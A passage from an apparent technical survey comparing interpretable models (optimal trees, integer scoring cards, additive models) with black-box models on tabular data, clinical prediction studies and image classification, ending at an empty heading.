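With the last kind of guess, the tree is certain to be optimal, among trees using the same questions and depth, only if the best such tree also misclassifies every case that the boosted model misclassifies. A poor boosted model can also lead to worse trees, as happened on an artificial dataset of 100 points arranged in two spirals, where the boosted model's accuracy was only 75%.

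Babbar and colleagues speed up the search with SPLIT, a program that searches fully over the first few levels of the tree and assumes greedy splits below them, because greedy choices near the leaves lose little accuracy. It can then replace the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. SPLIT is more than 100 times faster than full searches, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

### How many leaves are enough

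McTavish and colleagues compared their trees with a boosted model of 100 small trees on six real datasets: three on re-arrest, the FICO data, and two on whether people would accept a restaurant coupon. These are the test accuracies of individual trees on one fold of two datasets. The trees with 15 or more leaves come from DL8.5, a program that limits depth but doesn't penalise the number of leaves.

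| Re-arrest: leaves | Accuracy | FICO: leaves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.7% | 4 | 70.7% |
| 7 | 68.9% | 6 | 71.1% |
| 9 | 69.6% | 7 | 71.9% |
| 18 | 69.3% | 10 | 71.7% |
| 21 | 69.4% | 15 | 70.9% |

One percentage point is about 14 people in the re-arrest fold and 21 in the FICO fold, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. But accuracy clearly stops rising before the trees reach ten leaves.

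The number of leaves a tree needs to come within one point of boosting is harder to determine, because the paper shows the boosted model's accuracy only as a line on its charts. It describes the trees as close to that line or sometimes above it. For FICO, the Duke team's results offer a rough check. The five-level GOSDT trees averaged between 69.7% and 71.5% over five folds, depending on which boosted model guided the search. The best of these averages is slightly above Duke's XGBoost on the original columns (70.9%), but almost two points below XGBoost on Duke's step inputs (73.2%) and further below Duke's own additive model (73.8%). IBM's rule sets also reached about 72%. On this data, a handful of rules seems to get within two or three points of the best published models, and closing the rest of the gap apparently takes many more inputs.

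One of the ties is almost uninformative, because for takeaway coupons a tree that gives everyone the same answer is right about 74% of the time, and the best GOSDT trees reached only 74.6%. Across the six real datasets, no average test accuracy in the paper's tables of GOSDT and DL8.5 results exceeded 77%. Theory predicts that small models will do well on noisy problems like these.

On less noisy data, a small tree can be less accurate than other models however well the software searches for the best tree. Suppose an outcome is the sum of five independent inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tree that cuts every input in half needs 2⁵ = 32 leaves and explains 75% of the variation. Cutting every input into quarters raises that to 94%, but takes 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves. An additive model gets the same 94% from 15 cut-points, three per input, because it doesn't have to repeat the cuts for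 one input inside every branch of another. A tree with seven leaves can predict only seven different values, which is a severe limit when the outcome is a precise number such as a house price.

### The cost of yes/no questions

Cutting continuous inputs into a few yes/no questions before the search may reduce accuracy. A certificate of optimality proves only that the model is optimal among those that use the cut-points the program considered.

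McTavish and colleagues answer that their boosted model kept its training accuracy with only the remaining cut-points, so those cut-points are enough for a model that accurate. However, a hundred small trees can combine the same cut-points in far more ways than one small tree can. The paper's guarantee reflects this:

tree's error − boosted model's error ≤ λ × (leaves needed to copy the boosted model − leaves in the tree)

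Both errors are measured on the training data. With λ at 0.001 and nine leaves in the optimal tree, if a single tree needs 30 leaves to copy the boosted model, the optimal tree's error is at most 2.1 percentage points higher than the boosted model's. If copying takes 500 leaves, the limit is 49 points, which is too large to be useful.

Newer programs measure the loss directly by searching the original numbers. *Quant-BnB* (Mazumder, Meng and Wang, 2022) did this for shallow trees, but some trees with only three levels took hours. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) reached four levels with a program called ConTree, which skips cut-points that can't improve on the best tree found so far. For example, if a split at 35% debt leads to at least 120 mistakes and the best tree so far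 makes 100, a new cut-point that moves 20 or fewer applicants to the other side can't produce a better tree.

At the same size limit, ConTree was on average 0.7% more accurate on test data than optimal trees built from coarse yes/no inputs, and 5% more accurate than CART. The objection is therefore correct, but coarse inputs usually reduce accuracy only slightly, at least in trees this shallow. They can even help, as in the re-arrest example, where the search with fewer cut-points found a better tree because it had time to finish.

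### Scoring systems

Doctors use the CHADS₂ score to estimate stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being at least 75, and two for a previous stroke. A 78-year-old with diabetes and a previous stroke has four points, which a table converts to a stroke risk of 8.5%. According to *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026), the designers of CHADS₂ rounded the weights of a logistic regression to get the points.

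Rounding a regression's weights to whole numbers can make its predictions much less accurate. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, give the example of a regression with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The last three inputs drop out of the model, although together they could add 0.85 to a person's log-odds. The weights were also too small before rounding, because the usual way of limiting the number of inputs shrinks all the weights towards zero.

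RiskSLIM, the program behind the Kentucky re-arrest score, searches directly for whole-number points instead of rounding. It looks for the points that minimise log loss plus a penalty for each input used. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) explains that the points must also be small because people add them by hand. But the search is slow. Within 15 minutes, RiskSLIM could not finish for more than two inputs on the re-arrest data or more than one on the FICO data.

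FasterRisk usually finishes within minutes, but it does not prove that its result is optimal. It first finds a good regression with few inputs and decimal weights, then swaps inputs one at a time to collect alternatives that are nearly as good. Finally, it multiplies each set of weights by up to 20 numbers before rounding. Multiplying the weights above by 3, for instance, gives points of 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the risk table divides the total by 3 again. The program rounds one weight at a time so that each rounding can offset the error from earlier ones.

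This is a FasterRisk card for the chance that a breast lesion is malignant, among patients having a biopsy:

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |
| Aged 60 or over | 3 |

A 65-year-old with an irregular, circumscribed lesion scores 4 − 5 + 3 = 2, and the card's table gives a risk of 50%. A 50-year-old with an oval, circumscribed lesion scores −7, for a risk of 6.0%. The table follows the formula

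risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − 2)/3.28))

Each point therefore adds about 0.3 to the log-odds. In RiskSLIM a point always adds 1, so RiskSLIM can't represent finer differences between inputs.

The card's AUC was 0.853 on test data. A second card from the same run, which leaves out oval shape and gives one point for being 45 or over, had an AUC of 0.859. Its risk estimate for the 50-year-old is 9.7%, compared with 6.0% from the first card. Doctors could choose between the cards on medical grounds, but the patient's estimated risk depends on which one they pick.

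In *FasterRisk*, Liu and colleagues report higher AUCs than RiskSLIM's. The differences were largest on the re-arrest and FICO data, where RiskSLIM ran out of time, and its AUCs were still lower when it was given an hour. RiskSLIM's 0.051 deficit in Kentucky may therefore be partly due to the RiskSLIM program rather than the small size of the score. But the paper's main comparisons are with other ways of making scoring systems, so they don't show how many points a scorecard needs to match boosting.

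Recent work changes what the program optimises. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2024 method that chooses the cut-points and the points together, which is another answer to the objection about yes/no questions. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* maximises a close substitute for AUC. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, maximise *net benefit*, which counts correct detections and subtracts false alarms, weighted by how much the user minds them. For a doctor who acts on any risk above 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one detected cancer. Chi and Birbil report high net benefit, with competitive ranking and calibration, on public datasets and a large credit dataset.

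### Transparent methods compared on 216 datasets

Billa and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of transparent methods, on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes/no outcomes. They tested nine methods on the numerical outcomes and seven on the yes/no outcomes. Four methods appear in both groups, so the 16 they count are 12 different methods. The study ranks these methods against one another, but because it includes no black-box models, it does not measure the accuracy gap.

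For numerical outcomes, the methods ranked in a stable order. EBMs came first, although the study allowed them at most two pair terms. Symbolic regression, IGANN and polynomial regression came next, followed by trees, nearest neighbours and linear models. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula built from operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms. Its R² did not differ statistically significantly from that of EBMs, so a single formula may sometimes predict about as accurately as a set of curves. When one input was strongly correlated with the outcome, all the methods performed similarly, as Holte's results with one-rule classifiers would suggest.

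For yes/no outcomes, EBMs did slightly better than the rest, and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did worst. The other methods overlapped too much to rank. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict a dataset's average score from properties such as its size and how well its nearest neighbours agree. These properties explained 64% of the variation for numerical outcomes but only 28% for yes/no outcomes.

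The paper presents its main results as rankings and plotted distributions, without a table of average differences, so it doesn't give the size of the EBM's lead. In TabArena, LightGBM clearly beat the EBM on eight of the 13 numerical datasets, so if small trees usually trail EBMs on such problems, they probably trail boosting by even more.

GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the greedy program but was slightly less accurate, whereas ConTree was more accurate than CART under the same size limit. GOSDT's penalty on leaves probably explains the difference. Billa and colleagues set this penalty, λ, to at least 0.01, so every extra leaf had to correct mistakes on at least 1% of the training cases. McTavish and colleagues used 0.001 for the seven-leaf FICO tree in the table above.

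GOSDT also took about 100 times as long to train as the greedy program. Billa and colleagues call such delays an "interpretability tax", but lasso regression, which also favours small models by setting many weights to zero, was among the fastest methods. The final training runs were limited to 300 seconds each, so the delay would matter little to a lender that refits its model once a year.

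## Logistic regression and machine learning in clinical prediction

Doctors used simple risk scores long before today's black-box models. If the theory about noise is right, transparent models should do well in medicine, because patients with the same recorded facts often have different outcomes. Many medical studies have fitted both logistic regression and machine learning methods to the same patient data, and several teams have pooled the results.

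### The 2019 review of 71 studies

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) searched for papers published between January 2016 and August 2017. Of the 927 found, 71 compared the two approaches on a yes/no medical outcome and met the review's other criteria. The median sample size was 1,250 patients, and the median number of candidate inputs was 19. The median *events per variable* (the number of patients with the rarer outcome divided by the number of inputs) was only eight.

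The most common machine learning methods were single decision trees (30 studies), random forests (28), neural networks (26) and support vector machines (24). The review counted regressions that penalise large weights as logistic regression, and left additive models out of the comparison. It therefore doesn't quite compare transparent models with black boxes, since a small tree is transparent but counts as machine learning here.

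The 71 studies contained 282 usable comparisons of AUC. For each one, the reviewers checked for five possible sources of bias:

- The study tested a model on patients who had helped to build it, or didn't make clear that it hadn't.
- Only one of the two methods had its inputs selected from the data beforehand.
- The study treated continuous inputs differently, for example by cutting age into bands for one method only.
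- The two methods had different candidate inputs.
- The study corrected for a rare outcome with one method only.

The reviewers rated a comparison as having a low risk of bias if they could rule out all five problems, and a high risk otherwise, even if the paper was unclear. The most common problem was testing, which was flawed or poorly described in 48 of the 71 studies, often because the researchers had tuned settings or selected inputs using data from all the patients.

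The reviewers measured each difference in logit(AUC), which is ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), because AUC itself can't go above 1. A positive number means that machine learning did better:

| | Low risk of bias | High risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| All machine learning | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Single trees | −0.34 | 0.05 |
| Random forests | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Support vector machines | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Neural networks | −0.12 | 0.71 |
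| Other methods, including boosting | −0.09 | 0.31 |

If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75 (a logit of 1.10), the logit difference of 0.34 in the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias implies an AUC of 0.81 for machine learning (a logit of 1.44), which is a large benefit. For neural networks, the high-risk comparisons imply an AUC of 0.86. The 145 comparisons at low risk of bias suggest no benefit from machine learning.

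The average of 0.00 has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.18. From a starting AUC of 0.75, this interval corresponds to AUCs from 0.71 to 0.78, so either side could still have an advantage of about 0.03. This range is wider than the margins that matter in an equivalence test.

Bias is a plausible reason for the difference between the two columns, because leakage from the test patients tends to favour flexible models. But the high-risk studies may also have had different patients or richer inputs, so some of the flexible models' advantage in those studies could be real.

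### Objections and replies

Gradient boosting appeared in only 16 of the 71 studies, and the review gives no separate estimate for it. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used networks with a single hidden layer. This limited coverage is a strong objection to the review, since boosting performs much better than random forests in TabArena, and the review's data cannot resolve it.

Another objection is that 1,250 patients are too few for a flexible method to perform at its best. Christodoulou and colleagues accept that small samples are a limitation. They add that supporters of machine learning had claimed it copes better with large numbers of inputs, whereas simulations suggested that it needs more data than regression. That is a good reason to use regression in a small hospital study, but it doesn't show how the methods would compare with a million patients.

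Some researchers also argue that machine learning can't show its advantage when the data contain only a few inputs chosen in advance, as is common in clinical work. In the review's 23 comparisons with more than 100 inputs, the median AUC of machine learning was 0.005 lower than that of regression. This is weak evidence because all 23 had a high risk of bias, although comparisons with a high risk of bias tended to favour machine learning in the review as a whole.

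The studies also put logistic regression at a disadvantage. Only seven of the 71 clearly checked whether an input needed a curve instead of a straight line, and 63 did not mention interactions. An additive model might have done better than the regressions in the review.

The reviewers' explanation for the tie is similar to the argument about noise. Machine learning tends to work well when the signal is strong, as in reading handwriting, but the signal in clinical problems is often weak.

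Models with the same AUC can still differ in calibration, which 56 of the 71 studies did not discuss. Reporting was no better soon afterwards. In *Systematic review identifies the design and methodological conduct of studies*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023) examined 152 studies from 2018 and 2019 and found no measure of calibration for about 95% of the 522 models.

### How many events each method needs

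The simulations the reviewers cited come from *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014). The researchers started with three groups of real patients: 1,282 with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with serious brain injuries and 3,181 with minor head injuries. They copied each group six to 20 times to make larger artificial groups.

Next, they fitted a model to each artificial group and used its probabilities to generate new outcomes at random, so they knew the true pattern. They did this with five kinds of model: logistic regression, CART, a support vector machine, a neural network and a random forest. They then trained all five methods on samples of increasing size and tested them on the other half of the patients.

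The study measured how many events per variable each method needed before its *optimism*, the AUC on its own training patients minus the AUC on test patients, fell below 0.01. Logistic regression needed 18 to 23 for patients with serious brain injuries. Under most of the models used to generate outcomes, it needed 14 to 28 for patients with minor head injuries and 55 to 127 for cancer patients. CART needed roughly similar numbers, but its predictions were consistently poor. Neural networks and support vector machines needed far more than logistic regression. The random forest's optimism fell below 0.01 only when a random forest had generated the outcomes, and then it needed 163 events per variable in one patient group and 850 in another.

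The paper concludes that modern methods may need over ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression, which became stable at about 20 to 50. A study with 19 inputs and an outcome that affects 18% of patients would need 950 events, or about 5,300 patients, to reach 50 events per variable, and about 21,000 patients to reach 200. By the paper's standard, the median study in the 2019 review was too small even for logistic regression.

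Optimism is a questionable measure, though. A forest of deep trees nearly reproduces the outcomes it was trained on, so its training AUC is close to 1 however well it predicts new cases. Van der Ploeg and colleagues acknowledge that their forests were about as accurate as logistic regression on test patients. They also used default settings as far as possible, and tuning might have reduced the amount of data the forests needed.

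Even with the largest samples, which model predicted better depended on how the outcomes had been generated. For the cancer patients, when logistic regression had generated the outcomes, its AUC was 0.797 and the forest's was 0.784. When a forest had generated them, the forest's AUC was 0.929 and logistic regression's was 0.880. The second result probably overstates the forest's performance, because copies of the same patient could appear in both the training and test halves.

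Events per variable is only a rough guide to sample size, as the title of *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models is not simply related to events per variable* indicates. Estimating a strong effect takes fewer patients than estimating a weak one. Machine learning has no agreed formula for sample size, according to *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* (2026). Many medical studies don't meet even the old rule of thumb of ten events per variable. In *Systematic review of prognostic models in Parkinson's disease* (2025), only four of 25 studies met it.

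### Later reviews, by specialty

Reviews since 2019 have found more benefits from machine learning, but the size depends heavily on how the reviewers made the comparison. Four of them report average AUCs for each type of model:

| | Regression | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked coronary arteries | 0.78 | 0.81 (random forest), 0.82 (XGBoost) |
| Five-year survival of breast cancer | 0.79 | 0.82 (random forest), 0.84 (XGBoost) |
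| Leaks after stomach cancer surgery | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Poor recovery from stroke after doctors reopen an artery | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The heart figures come from *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches for predicting obstructive coronary artery disease* (2026), and the breast cancer figures from *Evaluating the Performance of Machine Learning Models for Predicting 5-Year Breast Cancer Survival* (2026). Both reviews average each method's scores across the studies that used it. Fifteen heart studies used logistic regression and 16 used XGBoost, but they weren't all the same studies, so the patients and inputs differ too. In the heart review, chance doesn't explain 98% to 99% of the variation between studies in the AUCs of these three methods. The 95% interval was 0.72 to 0.83 for logistic regression and 0.78 to 0.86 for XGBoost.

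Even less evidence supports the surgical result. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak after gastric cancer surgery* (2026) includes two machine learning studies and four regression studies, and calls the difference exploratory. In the stroke review, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy in patients with acute ischemic stroke* (2025), regression models scored between 0.78 and 0.87, and machine learning models between 0.65 and 0.98. The review suggests small samples and overfitting as likely reasons for the weaker ones.

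Comparisons within the same study are much more informative. *Prognosing post-treatment outcomes of head and neck cancer using structured data and machine learning* (2024) has some of the clearest evidence of a benefit from machine learning. It reports the C statistic, a version of AUC for the time until an event. The traditional method was Cox regression, which weights its inputs much as logistic regression does but also handles patients whose records end early. In five studies of cancer of the larynx, machine learning scored 0.71 to 0.85 and Cox regression 0.57 to 0.74. In three studies of head and neck cancer as a whole, the ranges were closer, at 0.70 to 0.79 for machine learning and 0.66 to 0.76 for Cox regression.

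The largest within-study comparison is in obstetrics. Zhang, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes*, reviewed 90 studies with a median sample of 18,201, far larger than in the 2019 review. They could compare the best machine learning model with the best logistic regression in 48 of the studies. The median gain in AUC from machine learning was 0.01 for premature birth, 0.01 for babies small for their gestational age and 0.02 for stillbirth. Only the gain for stillbirth was statistically significant. In a second analysis, which averaged the differences, the gain for premature birth was 0.03 (interval 0.01 to 0.06).

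Those gains are probably overestimates. Of the 1,439 models in the 90 studies, 1,163 were machine learning models, so the best machine learning model was usually chosen from more candidates and its result owed more to luck. Zhang and colleagues judged every study's evaluation to be at high risk of bias. Some models used information that isn't available at the time of the prediction, such as the baby's birth weight. Studies published since 2022 were no better than earlier ones in this respect.

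Studies in other specialties have found no benefit from machine learning over regression, including *Machine learning algorithms performed no better than regression models for prognostication in traumatic brain injury* (2020). But many ties come from studies that had little chance of detecting a difference. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for logistic regression and 0.885 for XGBoost in 78 patients. By its own calculation, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more, and the paper cautions against treating the result as evidence of equality.

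A small average advantage for machine learning looks more likely after the later reviews than it did after the 2019 review. On routine clinical inputs, a reasonable guess is 0.01 to 0.03 in AUC, though biased testing could account for much of it.

### Nineteen models of heart disease risk in England

*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models in predicting clinical risks* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) used the records of 3.66 million patients at 391 general practices to compare 19 models for predicting who would develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. The models included random forests, neural networks, gradient boosting, logistic regression and QRISK3, a Cox regression developed using data from British patients. All of them used QRISK3's 22 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, except the older American Framingham score, which uses fewer.

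All 19 models had very similar C statistics, of about 0.87. This is strong evidence that they perform equally well with these inputs, because with so many patients even a small advantage should have been visible. However, the machine learning methods were not given other information from the records that might have been useful, and several of the inputs they did use were often missing. The cholesterol ratio, for example, was missing for 65% of patients and had to be estimated.

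The models' predictions agreed much less for individual patients. Among patients with a QRISK3 risk of about 10%, one random forest gave risks from 2.9% to 9.2%, one neural network from 2.4% to 7.2%, and one logistic regression from 2.2% to 5.8%. Doctors might offer treatment to patients whose risk is above 7.5%. Of the 223,815 test patients above that threshold according to QRISK3, 57.8% would fall below it with another model.

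Much of this disagreement comes from how the models handle *censoring*, which happens when a patient's record ends before the ten years are up. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 1% chance of heart disease per year, and half move away after five years. About 100 will develop the disease within ten years, but the records will show only about 75 of them. A model that assumes patients stayed healthy after they left will estimate the risk at about 7.5% instead of 10%. When Li and colleagues removed patients lost to follow-up before year ten from the English data, only 0.45 million of the 3.66 million remained.

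Unlike QRISK3, the study's logistic regressions and machine learning models did not allow for censoring, and they substantially underestimated the risk. This barely affected their C statistics, which measure only ranking. Removing the censored patients changed the size of the predicted risks but not the disagreement between models, so censoring isn't the whole explanation. Even the same algorithm gave the same person different risks when run in two software packages.

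In this Rashomon set, many models rank the population equally well, but the choice between them, which may depend on someone's favourite software, can decide which patients get treated. Li and colleagues prefer explainable models that allow for censoring, such as QRISK3. Their results support this preference, because it doesn't reduce accuracy. But transparency alone isn't enough, since the logistic regressions were among the models that got the risks wrong.

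### Pneumonia and the asthma effect

In the 1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project still chose logistic regression for use on patients because of a finding from a different transparent model.

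That model was a set of rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was highly effective. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

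The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern about asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the project's researchers could have corrected this. They rejected the network because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with additive models, including one with pair terms of the same kind as an EBM. They also predicted which patients at a large hospital would return within 30 days of going home. These are the AUCs:

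| | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pair terms beat the random forest on both tasks and matched boosting on readmission. Its lead over boosting on pneumonia is too small to be reliable, because the test set contained only about 470 deaths. The tie on readmission is more convincing because that test set had 100,823 patients. The researchers developed the additive method themselves, and they did not test XGBoost.

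Logistic regression trailed the additive model partly because its inputs were coarser. For the pneumonia data, doctors had cut each continuous measurement into bands, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01, roughly two-thirds of its lead over logistic regression.

The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a reader could see this on one graph and delete or redraw that graph. In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more aggressive treatment. Researchers on the 1990s project had missed both of these patterns.

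A comparison of accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. A model in which asthma lowers the predicted risk therefore predicts their outcomes better than a corrected model would. Fixing the error could make the model safer but lower its measured AUC. Some of a black box's advantage in accuracy on past records may likewise come from patterns that should not guide treatment decisions.

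The readmission model is a less convincing example of transparency because it has 4,456 terms, far too many for a doctor to check. The team could still list the few terms that contributed most to one patient's risk.

### Models that read the whole health record

The models in all of these comparisons take a table as input, so someone must first turn each patient's history into columns. A *health-record sequence model* instead takes the history itself, as a dated series of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. It is a neural network that learns from many patients' records to predict what comes next, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

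The order of events can matter. For example, diabetes that begins soon after unexplained weight loss may be an early sign of pancreatic cancer, but a table with one yes/no column for each doesn't record which came first. *The Efficacy of Electronic Health Record-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Early Detection of Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) found that neural networks had significantly higher AUCs than logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. Logistic regression also had a higher AUC than random forests. But these are again averages over different studies with very different results, and the review's pairwise tests treated the variation between studies as only chance. The tests therefore overstate the statistical significance, and the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading events in order.

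The broader reviews provide little evidence on this question, because Christodoulou and colleagues excluded studies of very high-dimensional data and the best models in the obstetric review used a median of 22.5 inputs. The readmission study is more relevant, because its 3,956 columns included counts of hospital visits in the past three, six and 12 months. These counts were among the strongest predictors, and an additive model used them as well as boosted trees did. Simple summaries may therefore capture much of the useful information in a long record, but the study didn't include a sequence model to test this.

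A fair test needs at least three models on the same patients: a regression with the usual 20 or so inputs, a regression or additive model with counts and dates drawn from the full record, and a black-box sequence model. If a paper compares only the first and last, the difference in accuracy combines the effects of the extra information and the more complex calculation. The accuracy gap between transparent and black-box models is the sequence model's accuracy minus that of the better transparent model.

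## Classifying images from raw pixels

In the tables from earlier sections, people had already described each case using named columns. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is instead a list of 150,528 brightness values, and no single value shows whether the picture contains a dog. The outcome also has little noise, so image classification lacks both the informative inputs and the noisy outcomes that help transparent models match black-box models on tables.

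### Why a template fails after a shift

Suppose an image is a strip of four pixels, each dark (1) or light (0). A program has to tell one thick line (two adjacent dark pixels) from two thin lines (two dark pixels with a light one between them). A linear classifier gives each pixel a weight and adds up the weights of the dark pixels, so the weights act as a template laid over the image. Trained only on 1100 and 1010, it might learn a weight of +1 for the second pixel, −1 for the third and 0 for the others, and classify an image as thick if the total is above zero.

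| Image | Correct answer | Template's score | Pairs of dark neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | thick | +1 | 1 |
| 0110 | thick | 0 | 1 |
| 0011 | thick | −1 | 1 |
| 1010 | thin | −1 | 0 |
| 0101 | thin | +1 | 0 |

The template gets both training images right and all three shifted ones wrong. More examples wouldn't help, because no set of weights can classify all five images correctly. Together, 1100 and 0011 use every pixel once, as do 1010 and 0101. The two thick lines therefore have the same total score as the two thin pairs, so the thick lines can't both score above a cut-off while the thin pairs both score below it.

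Predicting from the most similar stored image also fails here. The image 0011 is a thick line, but it differs from the stored thick line, 1100, in all four pixels and from the stored thin pair, 1010, in only two, so the method mistakes it for a thin pair. Storing a thick line in every position would fix this, but real objects also vary in size, angle and lighting, so the number of examples needed grows very quickly.

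Counting pairs of dark neighbours, as in the last column, solves the problem, and an additive model with pair terms could learn to do this on four pixels. But an eye or a wheel covers hundreds of pixels, so the useful patterns involve interactions among far more than two pixels. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs and 4.7 million possible pairs.

A *convolutional network* applies the same small detector at every position. On the strip, the detector could compute max(0, xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ − 1), which is 1 if both neighbouring pixels are dark and 0 otherwise, and the network could add up the results. A network that small is easy to understand, but real ones stack many layers of detectors, each applied to the previous layer's outputs, and learn all the detectors from data.

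### Templates, trees and neighbours on handwritten digits

MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, is the easiest of the standard tests. In a 1998 comparison by Yann LeCun and colleagues, a linear classifier on the raw pixels misclassified 12% of the test digits, a nearest-neighbour method 5%, and a convolutional network about 1%. Breiman's results on handwritten digits showed that single decision trees do badly on this kind of input.

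People can still interpret part of each simple model. The linear classifier's weights for the digit 3, displayed as an image, usually look like a blurry 3. The nearest-neighbour method can show the stored digits on which it based its answer. A decision tree uses tests such as whether the pixel in row 12, column 9 is dark, which anyone can check but which have no meaning on their own.

MNIST also makes templates look better than they are, because its creators scaled every digit to the same size and centred it. That removed much of the variation in position in advance, just as credit experts had already summarised the payment histories in the FICO data.

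Two collections of photographs are much harder to classify. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny colour pictures (32 by 32 pixels) of ten kinds of object, so guessing gets 10% right. ImageNet's standard version has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers report *top-1* accuracy, the share of pictures where the model's first choice is correct, and *top-5*, the share where the correct class is among its first five.

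### Edges, patches and wavelets

Before deep learning became standard, researchers designed the inputs by hand. A popular method, SIFT, describes each small region of a picture by how strongly edges run in each of several directions. Moving the object by a pixel or two barely changes these measurements. Fisher vectors then summarise the regions as one very long list of statistics for a classifier. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) reports that this approach reached 74.3% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet in 2011, using an average of several models. Each edge measurement has a plain meaning, but the final list is too long to read.

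In the same year, Coates, Ng and Lee used scraps of the training pictures themselves as the features, and reached about 80% on CIFAR-10. Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, refined the idea:

1. The program cuts up to 60,000 patches of 6 by 6 pixels from random places in the training pictures. It rescales them so that the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar colours doesn't dominate the comparison.
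2. It compares the patch at each of the 729 positions in a new picture with this dictionary and marks the closest 40% of the entries.
3. It averages the marks within each region of the picture, and a linear classifier adds them up with one set of weights per class.

This method classified 86.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, or 86.9% with graded marks instead of yes/no ones. AlexNet, the convolutional network that made deep learning famous in 2012, reaches 89.1%. On ImageNet, with only 2,048 patches, the method's top-1 accuracy was 36.0%.

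A person can understand every step of the patch method, and nothing in it is learned except the final weights. Following a single prediction is harder, because the program marks tens of thousands of dictionary entries at each of the 729 positions. When Thiry and colleagues replaced the patches with random noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 78.6%, so most of the method's success comes from comparing and averaging across the whole picture rather than from what the patches look like.

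A *scattering transform* uses fixed features instead of learning them from the data. It passes wave-shaped filters over the picture at several scales and angles, keeps the strength of each response, filters the result again, and averages over small areas. On CIFAR-10, *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) reached 82.2%, according to Thiry and colleagues. Scattering is nearly as accurate as a deep network on MNIST, where the examples of a digit differ mostly by small shifts and distortions. But on ImageNet, a linear classifier on scattering features has a top-1 accuracy of only 26.1%. The filters are designed to cancel out only simple changes like these shifts and distortions, and two photographs of a dog differ in much more than position.

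Zarka and colleagues added one learned part, a dictionary D of 2,048 patterns. At each position, the program describes the scattering features β as a sum of a few patterns. It looks for amounts α, none of them negative, that minimise

½‖Dα − β‖² + λ × (sum of the amounts)

The first term penalises a poor match, and the second pushes most of the amounts to zero. With this step, the linear classifier's top-1 accuracy rose from 26.1% to 51.6%. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network raised accuracy to 59.2%, slightly above AlexNet's 56.5%.

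The program solves the minimisation in 12 repeated steps, which work like 12 layers of a network. Zarka and colleagues then let training freely adjust a second matrix in those steps. Accuracy rose another 3.6 points, to 62.8%, but the layers no longer solved the minimisation problem, so nobody could say what they computed.

Even the meaningful version is hard to read, although a mathematician can prove things about such a model that a user can't see in it. The picture has 196 positions with 2,048 amounts each, and about 4% of the amounts are above zero, so about 16,000 patterns are active in one photograph. Each is a pattern in filter responses rather than in pixels.

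### The gap to modern networks

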